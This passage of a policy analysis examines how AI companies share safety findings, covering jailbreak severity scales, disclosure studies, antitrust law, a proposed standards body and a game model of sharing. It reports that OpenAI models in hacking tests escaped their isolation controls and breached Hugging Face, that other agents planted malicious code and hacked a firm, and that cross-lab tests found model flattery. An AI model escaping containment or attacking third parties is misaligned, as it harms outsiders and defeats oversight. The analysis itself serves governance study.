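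The Frontier Model Forum's framework, released in November, also has four measures. Ferreira compared it to CVSS, the standard scale for rating ordinary software flaws. The three measures in Ferreira's headline closely match ones in Anthropic's draft. Amazon, Google and Microsoft worked on that draft and publicly backed the Forum's framework, so the framework probably grew out of the draft. OpenAI has now backed the framework too. The Forum didn't explain in its announcement how the scores combine, so the July calculation may have changed, and it may change again after the comment period ends on December 21.

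A shared scale would address one of Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaints, that a flaw one developer puts in its top category might barely interest another. It would do less to reduce companies' incentive to give their own flaws low scores. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers should be able to appeal to an independent expert, and that a company should need its leaders' approval to overrule the expert. Published statistics would show how often companies did so. The Forum's framework also covers only cyber threats, so biological jailbreaks still lack a common scale.

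### Whether Forum members disclose more

Forum members publish more about their safety work than other AI companies, but that may have little to do with the Forum. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

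The Forum's six members took the top six places. OpenAI led with 83.3%, and Amazon and Meta tied for fifth with 66.7%. IBM, the highest-ranked non-member, scored 53.3%. Members averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

Selection could explain much of that gap. The Forum's membership criteria already require the sort of public safety documents that earned points in the study, and the commitments suit frontier developers better than companies such as Salesforce and Palantir. Forum membership also raised scores directly, because one indicator gave a point for belonging to a body that shares information about risks. Seven companies got that point, largely because of the Forum, but it added only 3.3 percentage points to a company's score, about a tenth of the gap.

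The study can't show whether the sharing agreement made members more or less open, because its evidence ends three months before the agreement began. It also measured only what companies published, so a company could have kept a promise in private and still scored zero. Wang and colleagues accept that security is sometimes a good reason for withholding information, but argue that companies could probably reveal more without harming their finances, reputation or security.

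The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a newer ranking, fits the pattern less well. Anthropic had the highest overall grade and OpenAI led on risk assessment. Meta came fourth, while xAI, which isn't a Forum member, fell to seventh and received a failing grade. But in the previous edition xAI was fourth and Meta sixth, even though Meta was already a member. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each received only a C+ for risk assessment, a grade that indicates uneven testing and little input from outsiders.

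### The 2026 agent incidents

Several incidents in 2026 tested how well private channels and reporting laws work when a company's AI causes harm outside the company. The best documented involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published by OpenAI, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

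A members-only channel leaves out affected third parties such as Hugging Face. Reporting laws should fill that gap, but they did so only partly. In the September 2026 GovAI policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara notes that California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent outside investigation or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. Regulators could therefore know about a breach while other developers kept running tests with the same weakness.

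Other agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and hacked at least one major technology company. Some of the year's incidents involving OpenAI's agents stayed undisclosed for months. According to GovAI, the public learned of recent incidents from AI companies, the companies their agents had breached, independent researchers and government evaluators. These sources are mostly voluntary, so other incidents may remain undisclosed.

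Kara recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine serious cases, and developers would have to preserve specified data, make actions easier to trace to the agent that took them, and plan fixes that someone then checks. The lessons would go to the whole industry. Kara also recommends piloting safe harbors, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly. These could ease the Forum's worry that a duty to report near misses would discourage sharing. If they worked, the case for relying on voluntary channels would be weaker. Safe harbors remain a proposal, so there is no evidence yet about how companies would respond.

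The Hugging Face breach is also the kind of event that the Forum's channel should handle well. A model that escapes its test environment and breaks into another company has shown a capability of concern. With a warning, other members that run similar tests could have checked their own controls. There is no public record that OpenAI warned them through the Forum, and no title on the Forum's publications page refers to the incidents. This is weak evidence either way, because a confidential warning would leave no public trace and OpenAI could have contacted the other companies directly.

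## How competition and antitrust law limit sharing

A company may keep a safety finding from its rivals because sharing would put it at a disadvantage, or because its lawyers fear that sharing would be illegal. Clearer law would help a company that wants to share, but others could still choose to receive their rivals' findings without sharing their own.

### The incentive to listen without sharing

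Suppose companies A and B each find one flaw a month that also affects the other's model. To use invented numbers, a warning is worth 10 to the company that receives it, because it can fix the flaw before an attacker finds it. The company that gives the warning loses 4 because of the staff time, embarrassment and lost advantage.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets -4, B gets 10 |
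| A withholds | A gets 10, B gets -4 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If companies A and B deal with each other only once, each does better by withholding, no matter what the other does. Both therefore withhold and get nothing, although each would have received 6 if both had shared.

Repeated dealing can make sharing worthwhile. Let δ be the value of next month's payoff as a fraction of the same payoff now. Suppose each company shares until it notices that the other has withheld, then stops for good. A company that always shares gets 6 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 6/(1 - δ). A company that withholds gets 10 this month and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good when 6/(1 - δ) ≥ 10, or δ ≥ 0.4, so the companies can keep sharing if they value next month's payoff at least 40% as much as the same payoff now.

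That is a low bar, since a business facing ordinary interest rates values money a month away at about 99% of money today. But the 40% is what the sender loses by giving a warning divided by what the recipient gains from it (4/10), and this ratio differs between findings. A loses little by passing on a jailbreak it has already fixed. It might lose 9 by sharing test results that reveal what its unreleased model can do, and an exchange of such results would need a δ of at least 90%. If the sender loses more than the recipient gains, no amount of patience is enough to sustain the exchange. This suggests that members share jailbreaks more readily than results about dangerous capabilities. The few examples the Forum has given, such as collections of jailbreaks, fit that guess but are too few to confirm it.

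The calculation also assumes that B always notices when A withholds. If B notices only with probability p each month, the required δ rises to 4/(4 + 6p). That is 57% if B notices half the time and 87% if B notices one time in ten, and sharing stops if B never notices.

Patient companies could therefore tolerate a lot of undetected withholding. Their harder problem is that a company with nothing to report looks the same as one that is hiding something. If B stops sharing whenever A reports nothing for a month, it will soon cut off an honest partner, but if B tolerates the silence, A can take advantage of it.

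Members can sometimes notice when another member withholds a finding. An outside researcher might publish a jailbreak that the member had known about for months, or a competitor might test the member's public model and find that it quietly blocks a jailbreak that still works on other companies' models. Withheld findings about dangerous abilities in unreleased models are much harder to spot, because competitors can't test those models. No public document shows whether the Forum tells members how much each of them contributes. A count of contributions would help, though a member could pad it with trivial findings unless it also reflected severity. Because sharing is voluntary, a member that withholds findings breaks no rule, so the others could punish it only informally.

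Economists studied the same problem in ordinary computer security two decades ago. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn found that companies that share information can spend less on security and may still end up more secure. Without an added incentive, however, each company tries to free-ride on the others' spending, and they all invest too little. Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose reached a more hopeful result in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model, sharing and spending on security reinforce each other, and sharing is more valuable when the companies' products are close substitutes. Frontier models are fairly close substitutes, so strong competition doesn't by itself mean that sharing through the Forum will fail.

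Both models concern breaches that mostly hurt the company or its customers, whereas a jailbreak that helps someone make a weapon mostly hurts strangers. An AI company may therefore value a warning far less than the public does, and share less than the public would want.

### What antitrust law restricts

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn some agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. They usually judge exchanges of information case by case, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Current or future prices, costs, output and business plans are the riskiest subjects, because rivals who know each other's plans can coordinate without making an explicit deal.

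If company A sends company B a jailbreak and the filter that stops it, neither learns much about the other's prices or business plans. If A adds that it will delay its next model until March because of the flaw, it has revealed a business plan. If B agrees to wait too, the two have arguably agreed to limit output, and their good reasons may not protect them from antitrust liability. Safety results from an unreleased model fall between these cases because they also show a rival what A plans to release.

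The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, made a similar distinction in a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity. They wrote that cyber threat information is typically technical and very different from information about prices or business plans, and that antitrust should not block legitimate sharing. In December 2024, they withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. The agencies were still working on an update in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Companies have therefore had to plan their cooperation on AI safety without current general guidance.

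The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers firmer protection. It provides that companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose. Congress let the act lapse in October 2025, revived it that November and then extended it to September 30, 2026, so any protection after that date depends on another renewal. The act also covers only part of what the Forum's members share. It clearly covers the internet addresses of a hacking group and may cover a jailbreak as a way of defeating a security control, but it does not cover test results on biological weapons.

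Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a bill that would fill much of this gap. According to the Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, the bill would let companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. These topics resemble those in the Forum's agreement, and the last might cover adversarial distillation. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported the attempt to attach an exemption to the annual defense bill, and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Banks-Schiff text had become part of it. In mid-September, any AI proposal had little chance of passing by the end of the year.

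The Forum's members have exchanged findings since March 2025 without such a law. Antitrust concerns did delay them, since designing the agreement and its legal protections took about a year, and may still make them cautious about sharing the most sensitive results.

### The slowdown lawsuit and the waiver debate

The legal risk is greater when rivals discuss how fast to build. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to have that discussion in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on September 12, 2026. He argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He wanted the US government to enable talks between companies by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, publicly expressed support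 the same day.

Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued all four companies in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they argued that the companies had agreed to progress more slowly than competition would otherwise require, and that this makes a subscription worth less. They also cited a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged that competition pressures companies not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

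The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement. Public praise for a rival's essay is weak evidence of one, since each chief executive could have endorsed the idea without committing to anything. Private talks about a common pace would be stronger evidence. The complaint as reported targets the slowdown, not the exchange of jailbreaks or test results. Still, it shows why guidance from the agencies can't remove all the risk, because private plaintiffs can sue even when the government doesn't, and those who win antitrust damages collect three times their loss.

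OpenAI is less worried than Anthropic. Sam Altman, its chief executive, welcomed a federal framework for safety but wrote that the company did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests, because several existing routes offer some protection. Companies have long been able to describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. In 2000 the department told the Electric Power Research Institute that it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to share security information.

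Much of the opposition to a waiver comes from suspicion of the companies' motives. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with those companies and could suffer from standards that only they can afford to meet. That gives Gomez a commercial reason to object, but it also makes Cohere the sort of company antitrust law exists to protect. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse.

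The idea of an exemption also met resistance in Washington, where Republican senator Josh Hawley ruled out giving one to such powerful companies. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. That exemption would go well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay, and the disagreement is partly about which of the two the companies want.

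In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked the Chamber's antitrust contributors whether the law should treat an agreement between rivals to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection. One of the two positions it offered them was that no exemption is needed, because existing antitrust principles can identify genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation. An expert could reject special protection for agreements to slow releases and still support the Banks-Schiff exemption for sharing threat information.

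### Sharing outside the Forum

Some of the most informative exchanges between members have taken place in public. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests they had run on each other's models that summer. Each company ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some external safeguards relaxed. OpenAI tested how well Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 handled conflicting instructions and resisted jailbreaks, and whether they invented facts or schemed. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery of users, self-preservation, cooperation with misuse and attempts to undermine oversight.

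OpenAI found that the Claude models handled conflicting instructions well but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that o3 was as well aligned as its own models, or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse, including requests about biological weapons and terrorist attacks. Almost all the models flattered users to some degree.

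Both companies published these results even though they were embarrassing. A company also has less to gain by hiding a flaw if it knows a rival will test its model and might notice it. But the companies tested only released models, chose the tests themselves and had no obligation to repeat the exercise. They also remained commercial rivals. At the start of that August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude over alleged breaches of its terms of service, while promising continued access for safety testing.

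OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since talked directly. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters on September 15, 2026, that talks on safety had been under way for several weeks and needed no antitrust waiver. He cited airlines as competitors that help each other on safety. The comparison supports sharing lessons from accidents, but it is less useful for an agreement to slow AI development, because airlines that agreed to fly fewer planes would have a serious antitrust problem.

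### The planned Standards Authority

The September talks also concerned a permanent body. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traced the idea to a July essay in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards organization modeled on FINRA, the brokers' regulator. On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was involved, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Information, whose account Stan relayed in late September, that the three companies hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The sources said it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, but that its enforcement powers were still undecided.

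The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Without that oversight, the comparison with FINRA is weak. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and approves its rules, and most brokers that deal with the public have to join. A company expelled by a purely private authority could go on selling its model.

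Government supervision also gives a regulator some legal protection that private standard-setters lack. In 1982 the US Supreme Court upheld antitrust liability against the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, whose safety codes much of industry followed. A manufacturer's executive who sat on one of the society's committees had helped produce a letter implying that a competitor's boiler device was unsafe, and the manufacturer used the letter to win customers. An AI standards body run by three leading developers would need strong safeguards against the same abuse, especially if customers began to require its approval.

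Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission now at Brookings, objects to self-regulation more generally. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, he argues for making AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. *With AI we need both competition and safety*, an earlier Brookings publication, took a similar view and called for enforceable standards that apply equally to everyone, because otherwise some companies would cut corners.

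Wheeler's more recent example is a voluntary accord signed at the White House on September 29. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, promised internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to review the results. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, replied that it lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

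The companies respond to such criticism by saying that they want binding rules too, but would rather start work than wait for them. OpenAI supports a bipartisan House proposal that would require outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes principles for legislation alongside voluntary steps by Anthropic. Not wanting to wait is a fair reason to begin voluntarily, particularly when the president opposes strong regulation. But it doesn't answer Wheeler's objection, since a company can support a bill that has little chance of passing and meanwhile write the standards it will have to meet.

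### Companies outside the Forum

Most of the world's AI developers don't belong to the Forum. The nonmembers include xAI, Cohere, the French company Mistral, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Alibaba. In the invented example, a warning to the five other members is worth 50 in total if the flaw affects all of them. A sixth recipient would raise that to 60, with little further downside for the sender unless the new recipient leaked the warning.

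Leaving a company out can undermine a shared fix, because an attacker needs only one model that will help. If members fix a jailbreak and xAI never hears of it, the attacker can use Grok. The fix is still worthwhile if members' models are much more capable, since the attacker must use a weaker one. As outside companies' models catch up, a warning shared only among members protects the public less. Membership doesn't guarantee strong safeguards, as the cheap jailbreaks of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro showed.

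Chinese companies are the hardest to include. American members reportedly use the Forum to defend against Chinese developers, and export control law may limit what they can send to China. Many Chinese developers also let anyone download their models, and a warning that arrives after release can improve the next model but can't fix the copies already in use. Elon Musk nonetheless proposed in September that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" let rivals test their models before release. Such testing would require less trust than sharing through the Forum, because a company could look for flaws in a rival's model without relying on the rival to report them.
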